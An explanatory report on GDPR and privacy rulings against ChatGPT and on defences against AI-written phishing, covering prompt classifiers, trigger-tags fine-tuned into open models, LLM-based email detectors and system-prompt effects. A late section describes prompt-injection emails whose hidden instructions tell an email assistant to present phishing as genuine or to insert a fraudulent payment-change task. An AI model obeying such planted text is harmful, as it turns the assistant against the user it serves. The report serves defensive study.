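The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and lets people see, correct and erase data about them. Italy was the first country to take forceful action against ChatGPT under the GDPR. On 30 March 2023, ten days after the bug that showed users the titles of other people's chats, the Italian regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the service, agreed to changes and restored it by the end of April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

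The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the regulator announced a decision to fine OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", as quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026.

The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, explains that a company with a European base answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it is based. OpenAI had no European base when Italy began its investigation, but in February 2024 Ireland's regulator recognised the company's Dublin subsidiary as its base. The court held that Italy should then have handed the case to Ireland, as other European regulators had already done with their files on OpenAI. Italy's 2023 order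 led to changes in ChatGPT within weeks, but after three years the fine had not settled any question about training on personal data.

Complaints from individuals have also ended up in Ireland. In April 2024, noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to Austria's regulator about false personal information from ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024). According to AI News, OpenAI had admitted it could neither correct such errors nor say where the data came from. The case had reached the Irish regulator by January 2025, and noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending that December. A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns ChatGPT's false claim that a user had murdered two of his children. noyb listed that complaint as pending in November 2026.

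The Canadian authorities ruled on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May 2026. They found that OpenAI had collected too much personal data from the web and did not give people adequate ways to see, correct or delete it. Someone with a common name could learn only whether that name appeared in the training data. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI told the authorities that it now masks identifying details about private individuals before training. This masking applies only to later models.

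How far a right to erasure extends depends on whether a model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that models do not, because their weights record only statistical relationships between pieces of words. On this view, people could demand changes to a chatbot's answers but not to the model. OpenAI similarly argued in Canada that its models do not store copies of their training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view in December 2024. It said regulators must judge each model separately, and that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data from it is insignificant.

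GPT-3.5 would have struggled to pass that test, since Nasr and colleagues extracted real people's contact details from it for about $200. VaultGemma would be much more likely to pass. If LLaMA-2's weights contain personal data, Meta gives that data to everyone who downloads them. A regulator could order Meta to withdraw the model, but existing copies would remain, without the filters and blocklists that a hosted service can add.

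## Defences against AI-written phishing

Phishing is harder to filter than a leak of someone's phone number. A filter can search for the number's digits, but a fraudulent password notice can match a genuine one in everything except the link. Defenders can intervene when a model writes the message, when the mail system delivers it, when the recipient reads it, or after the recipient clicks the link.

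### Screening requests at the AI company

Refusal training often fails when a phisher splits a request into parts that look innocent. A company can add a separate classifier, a small program that labels the user's prompts as phishing or harmless. Saha Roy and colleagues built one from RoBERTa, a language model that developers often use to sort text. Two people labelled about 2,400 website-building prompts for it, using a written list of 35 features. For example, sending a visitor's data to another address counted as phishing, but choosing a font did not.

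The team classified each new prompt together with the earlier ones, because a single prompt may reveal little and waiting for the whole conversation would let the attacker get the finished site first. On these partial conversations, the classifier was 96% accurate. A second version, for email requests, was 94% accurate. Both were trained on prompts written by OpenAI's models but did almost as well on prompts from Claude and Bard, with accuracies between 92% and 96%.

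The email result probably overstates how well the classifier works. Its harmless examples came from the Enron emails and its phishing examples from real scams, so it could score well by learning to tell an energy company's office mail from a warning about a locked account. A harder test would include requests for genuine account warnings, which banks and shops have to write.

The tests also used roughly equal numbers of phishing and harmless prompts, whereas nearly all real requests are harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious and that a classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. Then

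$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 2\%$$

In a million requests, the classifier would flag 950 of the 1,000 malicious ones, along with 49,950 harmless ones. A company that blocked every flagged request would turn away about 53 harmless requests for each malicious one. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a thousand.

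### Monitoring accounts

A company can identify malicious accounts more reliably with a weak classifier by combining its results across each account's requests. In the same hypothetical example, suppose 1 account in 1,000 belongs to a phisher who sends only malicious requests. Each flag multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The probability is about 2% after one flagged request, 27% after two in a row, and 87% after three.

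This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely. A marketing agency that writes many urgent offers would trigger the same mistake repeatedly, so the company would need other evidence before closing an account.

Companies such as Anthropic ban scammers, but a banned user can open a new account or split the work across several companies' models so that no company sees all of it. Monitoring also doesn't cover models that people download and run on their own hardware, as the Braunschweig researchers did.

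In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) review 56 studies of AI-written phishing and conclude that screening prompts protects only services that have access to the prompts. Only three of the 18 defences they compared examine the prompt, and most of the others work on the finished message.

### Hidden tags in open models

The developer of an open model cannot monitor its users but can change the model before releasing it. *Paladin* (2025) proposes fine-tuning a model so that a request for phishing triggers a hidden tag in its answer. A mail filter that recognises the tag can block the email without seeing the prompt.

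The simplest tag is a fixed string that ordinary software can find. A less obvious one resembles a watermark, in which the model prefers certain words without changing the meaning. To detect it, the filter compares how probable a text *y* is under the tagged model, with weights θ\*, and under the original model, with weights θ:

$$\Delta(y) = \log P_{\theta^*}(y) - \log P_{\theta}(y)$$

A large positive difference suggests that the tagged model wrote the text. The filter needs a copy of both models to calculate the difference, and this method does not help identify emails written by any other model.

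The trigger is another weakness, because a tag that depends on the words "phishing email" would not appear when someone asks the model for a password reminder email. *Paladin* therefore also uses triggers that do not need a fixed phrase, but if these cover ordinary password reminders, the model will tag legitimate ones too. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) questions how robust such tags are. An attacker can also avoid the tags by using an older model released without them, such as LLaMA-2.

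Another proposal is to label AI-written email for its recipients. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compares this to the "external" tag that many organisations add to messages from outside. The label would show whether AI wrote the text, but not whether the sender is honest. Many people use chatbots to help write ordinary work email, so employees would see the label so often that they would probably learn to ignore it.

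### Chat models as phishing detectors

In 2023, Heiding and colleagues gave 20 emails to ChatGPT, Claude, Bard (which ran on Google's PaLM) and a chatbot based on LLaMA. Four were genuine marketing emails, four were existing phishing emails, and 12 were phishing emails the team had created. Of those 12, four were made with GPT-4, four by hand using the V-Triad method, and four with a combination of the two. The researchers first asked the chatbots what each email was trying to do, then how likely it was to be suspicious.

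Claude did best, but its results depended heavily on the question:

| Email | Claude recognised the intent when asked about it | Claude recognised it when asked about suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 100% |
| GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 25% | 100% |

With four emails of each kind, one email accounts for 25%. The second question also hints at the answer, so a model could do well on it just by becoming more suspicious of everything. Bard showed this problem when the researchers repeated a question about suspicion. Its estimate often rose by 10 to 20 percentage points each time, until it was certain that even harmless emails were suspicious.

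The study also found that the models were sometimes more accurate than people but often slightly less accurate. That comparison counted everyone who did not click as having detected the phishing, including anyone who never read the email. Claude's advice was perhaps more useful than its scores. It often suggested checking on the company's official website whether an offer existed, which protects the reader even if the model has misjudged the email.

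### Newer detectors and AI-written text

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five in practical use, on public collections of email. They scored each detector with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. A detector scores well only if it catches phishing and also lets harmless email through. These are five of the ten:

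| Detector | Human-written text | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Nine of the ten did worse on the AI-written text than on the human-written text. (ScamLLM is Saha Roy and colleagues' prompt classifier, used here to classify emails instead.) The human and AI texts came from different collections, so other differences between them may partly explain the drop.

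One controlled comparison used software to rewrite the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, and the detectors' results changed with the method. Another kept the instructions the same and changed only the model that wrote the emails. In that test, SecureNet, the best detector on human-written text, caught just 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek. A detector called XGBoost caught 87.8% of it, but its correlation was only about 0.20, which suggests that it also flagged many harmless emails. Good results on one model's phishing are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another's.

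Detection is difficult partly because many detectors rely on explicit demands. The emails that SecureNet caught and another leading detector missed were much less likely to sound urgent, mention a login or ask for information. AI also makes honest email more persuasive. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that AI-written text generally scored higher than human text for friendliness and similar qualities, and that the increase was often larger in harmless emails than in phishing. This weakened the signs that once separated the two groups.

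Security companies are trying to judge what the sender of an email wants the reader to do. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes one such approach from Proofpoint, which sells it. This makes sense because a phisher eventually has to ask for something. But real suppliers also ask customers to pay, so the detector still has to determine whether the request is genuine.

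Attackers also adapt to AI filters. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, July 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails with text added to mislead AI-based filters.

### When the email assistant makes the decision

Some email assistants now act on messages as well as summarising them, so a model's mistake can cause harm before a person has looked at the email. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested how much models' decisions about emails depend on the operator's instructions. Litvak gave 11 models 2,000 invented emails, of which 1,000 were harmless and 1,000 were phishing emails containing real malicious links. For each email, the model had to decide whether to follow the link or block it.

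The averages across all 11 models show the trade-off:

| Main instruction in the system prompt | Phishing emails let through | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Be helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Judge the email, with no further guidance | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini's results varied most with the system prompt. It let through under 1% of the phishing emails with one prompt and 97% with another, which told it to act as an executive assistant and avoid delays. The 97% is the worst case for one small model, not a typical failure rate, but a company might innocently write that instruction for an office product.

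Litvak then wrote more specific prompts, including one that told the model to check whether the sender's address and the link used the same domain (the part of an address that identifies its owner's site). GPT-4o-mini now caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the harmless ones.

That success depended on the test data, in which 98.4% of the harmless emails had matching domains. A colleague may send a link to a shared document or video call on another company's site, and GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 harmless emails of this kind. An attacker can also register a domain and use it for both the sender's address and the fake page, so that the two match. The model caught only 30.1% of 73 phishing emails that did this. In a sample of its mistakes and those of other models, nearly all the explanations treated the matching domains as a sign of honesty, so the models were following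 the instruction correctly but relying on evidence the attacker controlled.

Litvak also warns that specific instructions can make a good detector worse, because it stops checking for other signs. The best specific prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered its catch rate from 94.6% to 90.9%. But it also cut the share of harmless emails it blocked from 81.2% to 7.1%, so most operators would consider the prompt a large improvement. To deal with matching domains, Litvak recommends giving the model outside information, such as the domain's registration date.

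### Emails written for the assistant

An attacker can also target the reader's AI assistant through prompt injection. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), an October article for the security company Malwarebytes, describes emails that contain a visible message for the reader and a hidden one for the assistant. The visible message might offer a password-protected attachment. The hidden one tells the assistant to describe the email as genuine or urgent, so that someone who had ignored the email sees it again in a summary from a tool they trust.

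In one case, an invoice email contained instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The recipient would then read the fraudulent request as the assistant's own recommendation.

Attackers can hide these instructions in invisible text or in parts of the email's code that a mail program does not display. Reading email more carefully will not help, because people cannot see the text. Whether the model receives it depends on how the assistant prepares the email. A tool that passes only the visible words to the model would remove much of the danger, though Arntz quotes a developer who expects attackers to keep finding new ways to hide text.

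The examples come from Barracuda, which did not say how widespread the campaign was (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Sublime Security found hidden-text attacks in less than 1% of the traffic it saw, according to Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*. These attacks are therefore a small part of phishing so far, but they could do more damage as assistants gain permission to send messages or make payments.

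Barracuda recommends removing hidden content before a model reads the email, checking the model's output, and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. The approval step is the most dependable because it works even when the assistant has treated a phishing email as genuine, as long as the person approving the request verifies it without relying on the assistant's summary.

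### What awareness training achieves

Many employers rely on training to help staff recognise phishing. In the largest recent trial of such training, researchers sent ten imitation phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group, over eight months. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams* reports no significant relationship between having recently completed the compulsory annual course and falling for the emails.

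The trial also tested lessons that appear as soon as someone clicks a simulated phishing link. In total, training reduced phishing failures by just 1.7%, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. One likely reason is that few people studied the material. HR Dive reports that about 75% spent a minute or less on it, and a third closed the page without engaging with it.

SC Magazine UK's *Research* notes that 56% of the employees clicked on at least one malicious link over ten campaigns. This sounds worse than it is, because an 8% chance of clicking in each campaign would produce a total of about 57%. Still, an organisation cannot depend on its staff to spot every phishing email, since an attacker often needs only one person to make one mistake.

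A separate study of 12,511 employees, which Litvak cites, found that neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks. These two large null results are strong evidence against the usual courses, but a better course that held people's attention for longer than a minute might still work. The San Diego trial also took place in 2023 (Çıtak, 2025, *Uc San Diego study questions phishing training impact*), so it does not test lessons designed for personalised AI-written emails.

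Czybik and colleagues recommend adding personalised phishing to training. That would at least stop courses from teaching people that a message with their name and correct spelling is safe. Heiding and colleagues suggest tailoring the lessons to each person, because the same free gift attracted some of their participants and made others suspicious. No trial like the one in San Diego supports either idea.

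Getting employees to report phishing emails may be a more realistic aim than teaching them to recognise every one. If one employee reports an email quickly, the security team can delete it from other inboxes and block the link. The training trials mostly measured clicks, so they would not show this benefit.

### Giving attackers less to work with

Czybik and colleagues also advise organisations to limit public information that people can link to an email address. Their software started with only the address, and for thousands of the university's employees it found nothing to personalise an email with. An organisation could achieve something similar by replacing the addresses on its staff pages with a contact form.

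Removing personal information from the web may help only if the removal is fairly complete. In the Braunschweig trial, employees with short or medium profiles clicked on personalised emails about twice as often as those with long ones. Deleting half of a long profile might leave an attacker with all the facts needed for a convincing email. These groups may have differed in other ways, so the trial does not show what would happen if someone removed part of their own information. Many employees also need to be findable by strangers, and older copies of a page can remain online after the original is deleted.

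### Checking the sender instead of the text

Sender authentication lets a mail system check where an email came from, regardless of its text. Under the SPF standard, a domain's owner can publish a list of servers allowed to send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiving server checks against a public key. Under DMARC, the receiving server checks that the domain that passed one of these tests matches the sender's address shown to the reader, and the domain's owner can specify what should happen if it does not.

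These checks make it hard to forge an email from a bank's exact domain if the bank enforces them. A language model cannot help an attacker pass them, because better writing does not produce a valid signature. For this reason, Litvak's phishing emails did not use the domains of well-known companies.

Email authentication proves only that a message came from the domain it names. A criminal can invent a conference, register a domain for it and pass every authentication check. An email from a hacked account also passes, because the organisation's own server signs it. Barracuda's example of an email with hidden instructions came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation.

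### What passkeys stop after a click

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys, and protects people who have already believed the email:

1. When the user creates a passkey, their device makes a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to the website. It also records the website's domain.
2. When the user logs in, the website sends a new random number.
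3. The browser checks the domain. If it matches, the device signs the number with the private key.
4. The website uses the public key to check the signature.

A passkey is tied to the real site's domain, so the browser will not use it on a fake login page, however closely the page resembles the original or however well a model wrote the email. The user also has no password to type in by mistake. A one-time code sent by text message lacks this protection, because a victim can type the code into a fake page and the criminal can immediately enter it on the real one.

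Fake login pages are becoming easier to make. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) describes BlueKit, a kit that helps criminals produce convincing login pages and scam messages. Passkeys protect against such pages only if the website does not also accept a password. If it does, criminals can use the fake page to tell users that the passkey has failed and ask for their password instead.

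Attackers can also steal the login session, which keeps a user signed in after the website has checked their identity. *Trusted Login, Stolen Session* (Singh, Chadha and Kumar, 2026) describes device-code phishing, which misuses a login method meant for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions. The attacker starts a login on their own device and persuades the victim to approve it on the company's real website. Because the domain is correct, the victim's passkey works normally, and the attacker's device receives the session. A company can reduce this risk by switching off the login method for staff who do not need it.

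Passkeys offer no protection against phishing that works without a login. An employee who changes a supplier's bank details after reading a convincing email may send the next payment to a criminal without visiting a fake login page. Calling the supplier on a number already on file, not one from the email, would expose the fraud.
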